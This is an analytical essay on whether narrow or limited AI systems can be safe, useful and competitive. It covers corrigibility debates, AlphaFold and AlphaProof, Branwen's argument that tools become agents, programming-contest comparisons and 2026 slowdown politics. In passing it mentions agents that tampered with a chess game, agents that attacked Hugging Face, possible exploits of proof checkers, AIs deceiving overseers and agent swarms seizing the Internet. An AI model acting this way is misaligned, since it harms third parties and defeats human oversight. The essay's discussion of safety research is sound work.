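This stemmed from a disagreement about how much different abilities have in common. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system that drives red cars well will be very close to driving blue ones well, whether or not anyone wants that. He believed that proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people share more than they seem to, and that anyone who doesn't know what they share will overestimate how easy it is to build a system with one of these abilities and not the others. Ngo said that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction,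 because people tend to lump together abilities they don't understand. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for example, would expect anything that can see to hear as well.

The experiments on removable parts support Ngo to some extent, since researchers could remove much of a model's knowledge of virology and leave the rest working. But those experiments removed factual knowledge, while Yudkowsky was talking about general methods of solving problems, which nobody has shown how to remove.

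Ngo also imagined an AI that was good at experiments lasting hours or days but lost track of its task after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky considered such a limit sensible but unreliable. He cited a language model that was trained on a few hundred tokens at a time but turned out to handle several thousand. By July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents could pursue an aim for days. This doesn't refute Ngo, because he was describing a system whose makers chose not to train it for long jobs, and OpenAI chose to do so.

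Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarized Ngo's side as several ways to get important work from a limited system:

- People could use narrow systems, for instance to do alignment research, without those systems making long-term plans in the world.
- A general system could state plans without carrying them out.
- A system could pursue goals under constraints on its reasoning.
- A system could aim for plans with certain properties, such as deferring to a person, instead of for outcomes in the world.

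Ngo objected to the word "narrow". He was talking about any system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including general systems that only answer questions. He noted that people are general intelligences too, and not all of them could destroy the world. Someone could therefore agree with Ngo without believing that single-domain systems, such as chess engines, would be enough.

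Yudkowsky rejected the proposal about alignment research. He wrote that asking for weak, safe systems to do work strong enough to save the world was nearly always like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that such research would be dangerous however the AI did it, because of how powerful the research has to be. He saw little benefit in having people carry out the plans, since a plan powerful enough to save the world could also do terrible damage when people carried it out. According to Shah's summary, he accepted that the remaining designs are possible but argued that they tend to weaken the system's reasoning and that current methods probably won't lead to them.

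Shah agreed that powerful planning is frightening but was more optimistic. He thought that each of Ngo's measures raises the level of intelligence at which a flawed system would cause extinction. For example, if a system only states its plans, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice that it is fatal. On the imaginary scale, if several measures together raise the threshold from 40 to 75, a job that needs 70 becomes safe.

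Yudkowsky responded by asking for a concrete example. He thought "AI that helps with alignment" sounds both powerful and safe only because people picture different things when they consider its power and its safety. The phrase could mean an AI that hands over a finished theory of alignment, which would be powerful and deadly, or one that helps people read the literature, which would be safe and change little. It could also mean training methods that help people interpret a network's internal workings, which researchers were already pursuing and which he didn't expect to be enough. Shah said he meant these training methods, so the two disagreed about how much such methods could achieve.

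Yudkowsky also argued that if help with the literature could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a machine might do a hundred times as much reading as people could for the same money. At $50 an hour, $50 million buys a million hours of human work, or about 500 working years, and no realistic budget would buy a hundred times that. Large amounts of cheap, ordinary thinking could therefore be useful. It is unclear whether they could be pivotal, and Shah himself didn't think literature reviews were the main thing to consider.

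### Goals that are safe but useless, or hard to state

A builder could try to make a system less dangerous by giving it a goal that makes power unattractive. Most goals give a capable system a reason to stay on. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, imagines an exception called Sleepy-Bot, an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. Even with superhuman intelligence, Sleepy-Bot might shut down and leave the world as it was.

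Harms takes little comfort from this. Builders could easily give the system a slightly different goal, and it might then seek power. The intended goal also makes the system useless, and since developers want capable systems, they will tend to select against such goals. Giving Sleepy-Bot a job doesn't solve the problem. If it can switch off only after it has delivered the coffee, it behaves like the original coffee robot.

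Harms would instead make corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct the system, its only goal. Asked for coffee, his agent would confirm the order, check that the cup wouldn't burn anyone and then bring it. He thinks this goal is simpler than human values and so easier to instill, and that an agent that had mostly acquired it would help people correct its remaining flaws. His agent could still think about anything. If he is right, a suitable goal would provide most of the protection that Yudkowsky wanted from limits on thinking. But his agent would also build a biological weapon if its owner insisted, after checking that the owner understood the consequences.

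People also find it hard to say exactly what they want from a limited task. Yudkowsky gives the example of the order "just paint all cars pink." The person giving it doesn't want the AI to paint everything pink in case some of it turns out to be a car, to paint the cars white and shine pink light on them, or to build machines that go on copying themselves after painting the last car. People leave these limits unsaid, but the AI's designer has to find a way to make the AI respect them.

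In a 2022 discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, argued that a limited task could be harder to specify than everything a person wants. An agent's overall goals are a natural object, she said, and probably have a fairly short mathematical definition. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" isn't natural, because most of its complexity is in the word "undesirable". An AI with the right definition could observe a person, work out their goals and pursue them without anyone having to list the side effects.

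Yudkowsky replied that people don't have goals in such a convenient form. An AI would have to learn what they want from data gathered while it was still weak, then apply what it learned to options far stranger than any in the data. People couldn't reliably correct it, because a powerful AI could fool them. Kosoy answered that the AI could infer people's goals from the processes running in their brains before anyone switched it on, so deceiving people later wouldn't change the answer. She admitted that her theory defined these ideas only roughly.

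Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that limited tasks aren't necessarily easier in every respect, but he thought a limited AI might be possible within a year or two of the first AGI. He couldn't see anyone successfully building an AI that pursues all of humanity's considered wishes in that time. He also suggested avoiding the need to define side effects by limiting what the AI thinks about, for example to the physical state of one small volume of space.

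John Wentworth, who helped develop the tool-based account of corrigibility, objected that a system that optimizes one small volume and ignores everything else would have plenty of side effects. For example, he expected it to release an enormous amount of heat if it built molecular machines there. Bensinger accepted this for an extremely intelligent system, but he was picturing one that was only slightly superhuman, perhaps working in Antarctica under close monitoring. He thought its waste would be dangerous in the way a factory's is, but wouldn't be designed to escape people's notice, because the system wouldn't be thinking about the people outside. He guessed that being able to restrict an AI's attention like this would be more than 80% of the way to saving the world, but he didn't know what research would make it possible.

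Kosoy's argument is a problem for impact penalties because their designers have to decide which changes count. It is less of a problem for Bensinger's proposal, because "this cubic meter" is much easier to define than "undesirable". But his proposal depends on controlling what a system thinks about, and the best attempts so far can only remove subjects from small models.

### Proteins and proofs

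AlphaFold, a system from DeepMind, is the best-known example of an AI doing important work within one domain. It predicts the folded shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already found, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

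AlphaFold does a useful task without planning. It predicts the positions of a protein's atoms, and its training score measured how close those positions were to the real ones, which is almost exactly what biologists wanted to know. This left little room for it to score well in an unforeseen way that biologists didn't want. It also learned from examples that biologists had spent decades collecting. Few other jobs have such a precise score and so much data, which limits how far this success generalizes.

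Both sides of the debate can cite AlphaFold, a narrow system that solved a problem that had defeated people for half a century. Its success supports Ngo's side, but Yudkowsky's side can point to what the solution might make possible, since a superintelligence would need to predict how proteins fold to design molecular machines. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could make such predictions, and Yudkowsky noted in 2022 that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold.

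Mathematics provides a second test. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof came close to the kind of mathematician Yudkowsky had described. It learned by searching for proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though people had to translate the problems into Lean and it needed days to solve some of them. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of six, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. In 2026 general models were producing new mathematical results, some with proofs that a program could check.

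A mathematician can accept a checked proof without trusting the system that wrote it, so these results come close to the output that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2021. But they came from general systems, and the checker confirms only that a proof is correct, not that the model thought only about mathematics. It also doesn't check whether the statement in Lean means what the mathematicians intended, so a person still has to read that part. A general agent with access to a computer might look for an error in the checker, much as some agents tampered with a chess game.

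Easily checked outputs make a system's answers safer to use, but they don't make its thinking narrower. AlphaProof shows that a more specialized system can make substantial progress in mathematics, and the later results don't rule out further progress with such a system. Developers had other reasons to put their effort into general models.

### From a protein to a medicine

Suppose a company wants a new medicine that works by sticking to a particular protein in the body and blocking it. The table divides the work into steps and marks those that would require an AI to combine subjects or model people if it did them itself.

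| Step | Does it combine subjects? | Does it need models of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the protein to block | Biology and medicine | Little |
| Design a protein that binds to it | No | No |
| Make the design and test it in a laboratory | Mostly laboratory science | No |
| Check that it is safe in a living body | Several branches of biology | Bodies, but not minds |
| Manufacture it in quantity | Engineering and purchasing | A little, to deal with suppliers |
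| Test it on patients | Medicine, statistics and logistics | Yes, to recruit patients and keep them in the trial |
| Get it approved | Medicine and law | Yes, to answer the examiners |
| Price and distribute it | Economics, law and transport | Yes, to deal with buyers, doctors and patients |

The design step suits a narrow system very well. One program proposes shapes that would fit against the target, another chooses building blocks that should fold into each shape, and a predictor such as AlphaFold estimates whether the result will bind. The search can stop after 50 promising designs, which the company then makes and tests. Unforeseen maxima still occur. For example, a design might score well because it is sticky and would bind to almost anything, including proteins the body needs. But the program has no model of the laboratory staff and no incentive to mislead them, so an ordinary test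 against other proteins is likely to reveal the fault.

From the trials onward, most of the difficulty involves people. Patients have to agree to take part, and examiners have to be satisfied that the evidence is sound. A system that did these steps by itself would need to know what persuades patients and examiners, the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky most wanted to keep out of an early AGI. But the company can use the narrow system for the design and leave the rest to its staff, who already know how to run trials and apply for approval.

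This approach is slow. Suppose the whole process takes 12 years, including one year for design. An AI that designs the protein in a day saves about 8% of that time. It might help more by producing better designs. If one in five medicines passed its trials instead of one in ten, the company would run half as many trials for each success. These are large benefits from a small amount of safe thinking, but patients still wait 11 years for this medicine.

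If the company instead told a general agent to get the medicine to patients within a year, the best plans would focus on the people who cause the delay. The agent might look for a way to recruit patients who hadn't understood the risks, or for an argument that would persuade an examiner to waive a trial. The chemistry and the medicine are the same, but the deadline makes dangerous kinds of thinking useful.

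A reader commenting on *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* claimed that safe, narrow AI could deliver almost every specific benefit expected from AGI, including longer lives, a stabilized climate and software that counters propaganda. The protein example supports this for much of medicine, if people are willing to wait and do the rest of the work. The example applies poorly to propaganda, because a system that counters propaganda has to understand what persuades people.

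Yudkowsky's pivotal act has the tightest deadline, because he expects other developers to catch up within months or a couple of years. With more time, narrow systems and the people who use them could do far more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for countries to stop large-scale development of general AI everywhere, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold. Governments would then be responsible for preventing the catastrophe, so narrow systems would only have to be useful.

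## Whether limited systems can compete

If governments stopped the development of general AI, narrow systems would have no stronger rivals. Unless that happens, a developer who limits a system competes with developers who don't. The performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer is often called the alignment tax. A developer can give up a lot and still have a useful product, but customers, investors and armies can choose a rival that gives up nothing.

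The limits described so far put systems at a disadvantage in different ways. People take time to approve decisions. A restricted search misses some good plans along with the dangerous ones. A developer who builds a separate system for each task has to pay for each one, whereas a general system can do many tasks.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responded to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore it. On this account, a tool works out which action would score best and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. Because most software keeps these steps separate, Karnofsky expected that developers could run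 even an AGI as a tool, and that this would be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

Branwen's economic objection is that the person who reads the display becomes the slowest part of the process. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people's part of a job takes a share h of the original time and an AI does the rest s times faster, then

speedup of the whole job = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

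Suppose people keep a part of a job that takes 10% of the time when they do all of it, and an AI does the rest. An AI that works 10 times as fast as people makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and one that works 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. No AI can make the whole job more than 10 times as fast while people keep their part. A rival that gives that part to the AI as well gets the full speedup of 10 or 100 times. Keeping people involved therefore makes the job take about 2 times as long with the weaker AI and about 11 times as long with the stronger one, so this part of the disadvantage of working safely grows as AI improves.

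The rival has this advantage only if it can do without the people. In the medicine example, patients and examiners would slow every company's drug, however little work the company's own staff did. The law puts limited systems at the greatest disadvantage in work such as high-speed trading or cyberattack, where nobody outside the process has to agree to anything.

Branwen adds that human involvement may eventually make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from the opposing person's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is good evidence that people eventually stop improving an expert system's ordinary decisions. It is weaker evidence against keeping people involved to catch rare disasters, because a bad chess move can only lose a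 game.

His other objection is that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a seal fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing at random temperatures, the engineer would need roughly a thousand tests to find it to within a degree or so. Choosing each temperature after seeing the last result, the engineer could halve the remaining range every time and would need about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in records of human games, but it became superhuman only after it began playing against itself and exploring positions that no record contained.

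Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof has conditions, including that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns only the score. When the score leaves out something people care about, the less restricted system can score higher but do worse at what people want, as happened in the MONA programming experiment.

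Much of what Branwen counts as action would also be harmless in a limited system. A network that chooses how long to work on a hard input, or which example to train on next, is an agent in his sense, yet it may never model anything outside chess or protein shapes. Builders who follow the minimality principle can allow these choices. Systems that collect their own data from the Internet or design their own successors are harder cases.

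Large language models fit his prediction only in part. They acquired most of their knowledge as a tool would, by predicting a fixed body of text. But developers then trained them to act, and demand seems to have been the main reason. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that companies make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's own advice may also favor making it an agent. When someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, the AI itself is an exceptionally effective resource, so the best plan may be to let it act.

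### What consulting people is worth

On Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether task-directed AI could compete. Christiano thought that having to consult people would leave a genie, Arbital's term for a task-directed AI, "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". Yudkowsky replied that its builders would avoid many philosophically difficult problems, without any computational disadvantage.

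Christiano and Yudkowsky compared the genie with different alternatives, so both can be right. Christiano compared it with an imagined copy that mostly predicts people's answers instead of asking, and the genie is plainly slower than that copy. Yudkowsky compared it with a sovereign, which has a harder problem to solve. In a race, however, the likely rival is an agent from a developer who has done neither kind of safety work. That developer also skips the philosophical problems, so avoiding them gives the genie no advantage over this rival, and Christiano's worry about speed remains.

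Yudkowsky gave a reason to think the consultations are worthwhile. Suppose a person would raise an important objection in one out of every 100 rounds of orders. A copy that always predicts the person's most likely response will never object. Each prediction is reasonable, but the missing objection could lead to a catastrophe. A copy that drew its responses at random, in the right proportions, would object about as often as the person does. So the example counts more against the first kind of copy than the second, and how much it counts against the second depends on how accurate the proportions are.

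They also agreed that people would contribute ability as well as goals to an early genie, because it would be worse than people at some things, such as reasoning about other people. Consulting people at that stage improves the results and may not be a disadvantage overall. It becomes a disadvantage once the AI is better than people at everything they check.

### General systems against specialized ones

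It is harder to calculate how much a restricted search reduces performance, but several contests have compared specialized and general systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared systems on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed strategy. This system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped the programs that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600. The later general model o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI gave o3 no such strategy and submitted the 50 answers on which o3 had used the most computation. In training, o3 had learned to write slow, simple programs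 and check its faster ones against them.

On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673 and o1-ioi, a specialized version of it, had 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724. Specializing o1 therefore raised its rating by 541 points, slightly more than o3's 510-point lead over o1-ioi. The comparison doesn't show that o3 did better because it was general, since OpenAI also trained it with much more computing power. A specialized version of o3 might have done better still.

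At the mathematical olympiad, a general Gemini model scored 35 points in 2025, a year after the specialized AlphaProof and a companion geometry system scored 28. But Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind gave the Gemini model extra training on mathematical problems and proofs, a collection of high-quality solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. They also planned to continue with the specialized systems, and expected the most useful tools for mathematicians to combine both approaches.

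Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, make a broader claim, that a single general system matches or beats specialized tools in six domains. A language model proposes a piece of text, such as a program or a set of instructions. A test returns a score and an explanation of what went wrong, such as an error message, and the model tries again. The system's best results include:

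- instructions that raised a small model's score on a mathematics contest from 46.67% to 60%, compared with 51.33% for a tool built to improve instructions;
- programs for graphics chips, 87% of which ran at least as fast as the standard versions;
- a way of packing 26 circles into a square that slightly beat the published result of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves code.

Some of the comparisons are not with specialized tools. The headline saving of 40% on cloud computing costs, for instance, is relative to a standard method for finding shortest paths. Breadth also hurt in one case, when the system worked on eleven sizes of the circle problem together and its score for 26 circles fell from 2.6360 to 2.5973, because good packings for different numbers of circles have little in common. The joint search did better on programs for graphics chips, which do share useful tricks.

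This general system's outputs are often narrow. Its circle-packing program is more than 900 lines long and can only pack circles. A developer could run the general system once, under supervision, and then use only the program. That would be close to Yudkowsky's advice to do the dangerous kind of thinking as few times as possible, although the program might contain flaws that the supervisors missed.

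A specialist system has since done very well at the IOI, the contest where o1-ioi lost to o3. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues trained NVIDIA's general Nemotron models further on 22,000 contest problems and added a procedure that submits programs, reads the scores and tries again (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). One of their systems scored 535.4 points during the 2026 IOI, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and at its peak it used 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful chips.

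Specialization made the biggest difference to Ficek and colleagues' small model, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Its average score for single attempts at the 2025 problems rose from 130 to 291 points, higher than that of an unspecialized Nemotron model that uses 55 billion parameters at a time. But GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, scored about 396 without any such training, more than either of the specialized Nemotrons. For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues trained their specialized system on GLM-5.2's worked answers. They compared the 2026 result with human contestants but not with a leading general model.

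These contests only indirectly measure how much performance a system loses when it is limited for safety. Extra training on programming adds a skill without removing the model's knowledge of people or networks, so o1-ioi and the specialized Nemotrons were hardly more limited than the models they came from. AlphaProof, which searched only for formal proofs, is closer to what the minimality principle requires. Nobody has yet run the fair comparison described earlier, between limited and unrestricted versions of the same system.

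### Small models for routine work

Specialized systems often cost less than general ones. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that small models are powerful enough for much of what agents do, because agents repeat a few specialized tasks with little variation. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. *Exstill* (2026) repeats both figures in support of a new chip. These estimates come from interested parties, since Belcak's group works at NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.

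Yang, Zhao and other university researchers tested the idea more carefully in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), giving seven routine business tasks to three small models. They concentrated on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and checks. In one task, an agent had to process equipment requests and keep each department within its budget. A leading Gemini model got 97.3% right at $0.22 per request, while a small model in the same harness got 75%. The researchers then had another AI agent rewrite the harness, and it gave the small model a fixed plan, removed the tools it didn't need and stopped it from sending the same message twice. With these changes, the small model got 98.3% right at 8% of the Gemini model's cost.

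This result is encouraging for limited AI because the restrictions improved the work. A weak model with fewer tools has fewer ways to go wrong. But the budget task was one of the better cases. The new harnesses significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model, and the weak model caught up with the large one in only 7 of these. The harnesses helped most on tasks where every instance followed the same steps.

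Using one system per task is expensive because each task also needs its own harness. The small model saves about $0.20 per budget request, so if adapting the harness cost $2,000, a company would recover the money after about 10,000 requests. A company with a hundred rare tasks, each coming up 50 times a year, would do better to pay for a general model. Narrow systems are therefore likely to take over common, repetitive work first and leave unusual jobs to general agents. An AI that writes harnesses cheaply would make narrow systems worthwhile for rarer tasks, but a general system would again be designing the narrow ones.

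In *Delegent* (2026), a leading general model, GPT-6.1-Sol, managed programming jobs and handed the easy parts to a small model. On one benchmark, this cut the bill for the leading model to a third without reducing the number of jobs completed, while the small model completed far fewer on its own. This is the recombination problem from the earlier discussion of AI services, in which a narrow model does much of the work but a general agent still decides what to do next. Small models can make general agents cheaper too, so their lower price doesn't by itself favor limited systems.

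### One use, or a careful customer

Defenders of limited AI can answer that if people need it for only one decisive job, it just has to finish that job before a rival catches up, even if it couldn't compete in a market afterwards. If a developer has a lead of L months and an unrestricted system would need T months for the job, limits can slow the work by a factor of up to L/T without using up more than the lead. Whether narrow thinking is enough for such a job is a separate dispute.

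In September 2026 David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with a six-month lead could accept limits that doubled the length of a three-month job and still finish first. But the leading companies may be much closer to one another than that, and the smaller a developer's lead, the less time it has for caution.

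Another answer is that customers will pay for predictable systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win business from large companies, because many of its safety measures also made its models more reliable and easier to control. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further in September, according to the Chinese news report *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (澎湃新闻, 2026). He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so every developer has a strong natural incentive to align its models, and those that neglect this will fall behind.

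This is probably right about faults that hurt the customer. It's less convincing about harm to others, such as Hugging Face, which agents attacked because of a test it had no part in. Customers also want persistent agents, and OpenAI has acknowledged the tension between persistence and staying within authorized limits. A customer who wants reliability can instead buy a well-behaved general model, which is what Anthropic sells.

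Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, gives a reason to think narrow products might be better. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times in October 2026, he blames the recent incidents on how developers train models, not on models becoming too advanced to control. Companies use reinforcement learning to push a model toward high scores in coding, legal work or mathematics, and each round adjusts all of the model's weights. He suspects that each round adds an ability but distorts the rest, which would produce cheating, overconfidence and flattery. He compares the result to a car with an excellent engine but faulty steering and brakes.

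Acemoglu proposes simplifying the measures that developers train on and building applications for particular domains, with measures suited to each. More realistically, he says, these applications would use only some of a general model's abilities. If a company optimizes a model for legal work and uses it for nothing else, optimizing for a high score there shouldn't cause wider problems. His conclusion is similar to Yudkowsky's, but he rejects Yudkowsky's premise that the danger comes from capability.

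Acemoglu admits that nobody can be sure of the diagnosis, because the models are so opaque. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training had broad effects, supports part of it. The case for the remedy, domain-specific applications, is weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a narrow task in one domain, but no limit on the actions they would consider. A domain-specific application would need that limit too, and one that only draws on part of a general model may not have it. He blames the race toward AGI for the problem, but his article gives developers no competitive reason to leave that race.

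### Slowing everyone down

If all competitors accept the same safety burden, none of them loses ground to the others. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy and a legislative proposal for testing the most advanced models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) observed that by August the leading companies seemed to be slowing down without a formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

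On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the Internet through a network of hijacked computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said they supported a slower pace but did not agree on how to achieve it.

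A slowdown would reduce how far limited systems fall behind, even if it included no rules about limited designs. Suppose that limiting a system sets its developer back three months. If the leading models improve by 10% a month, the limited system is about 25% weaker than its rivals, and if they improve by 5% a month, it is about 14% weaker. The developer would still have to explain that gap to its customers. The slowdown proposals mostly concern how fast abilities grow and who tests them, so a company could comply with all of them and still build unrestricted general agents, only more slowly.

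Smaller companies object that a freeze would keep the current leaders ahead. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Bellamy says that whoever has the strongest model at the time would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power and money. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against inflated markets, accused the leaders of self-interest, arguing that warnings about their own power are good publicity before they sell shares to the public. His suspicion may be justified, but a rule can benefit the companies that propose it and still reduce the danger. Exempting narrow systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, would be a more useful response to the smaller companies. It would help a start-up that designs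 proteins, but not Bellamy's institute, which builds general models.

Private agreements also have a legal problem. In September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the customers' subscriptions. Whatever the courts decide, the customers are right that companies that jointly accept limits for safety are agreeing to sell a weaker product than they could. The companies would be in a stronger legal position if a law required those limits.

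Others see no need for a slowdown. President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that innovation and safety are compatible, that AI safety needs no new legislation, and that a company should run fast and pause if it feels it is losing control. His rule leaves each company to judge its own systems while its rivals keep going, which is when pausing hurts it the most.

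Rivalry between countries is the hardest objection to meet, because no American law binds a Chinese developer. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The Chinese experts in the article replied that both sides of the American debate want to hold China back. Beijing's criticism was sharp enough that TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) put the phrase "Cold War tactic" in its headline. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed negotiating a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI won't escape human control. Her plan would bind the competitors that matter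 most, but each government would have to trust or verify that the other had stopped.
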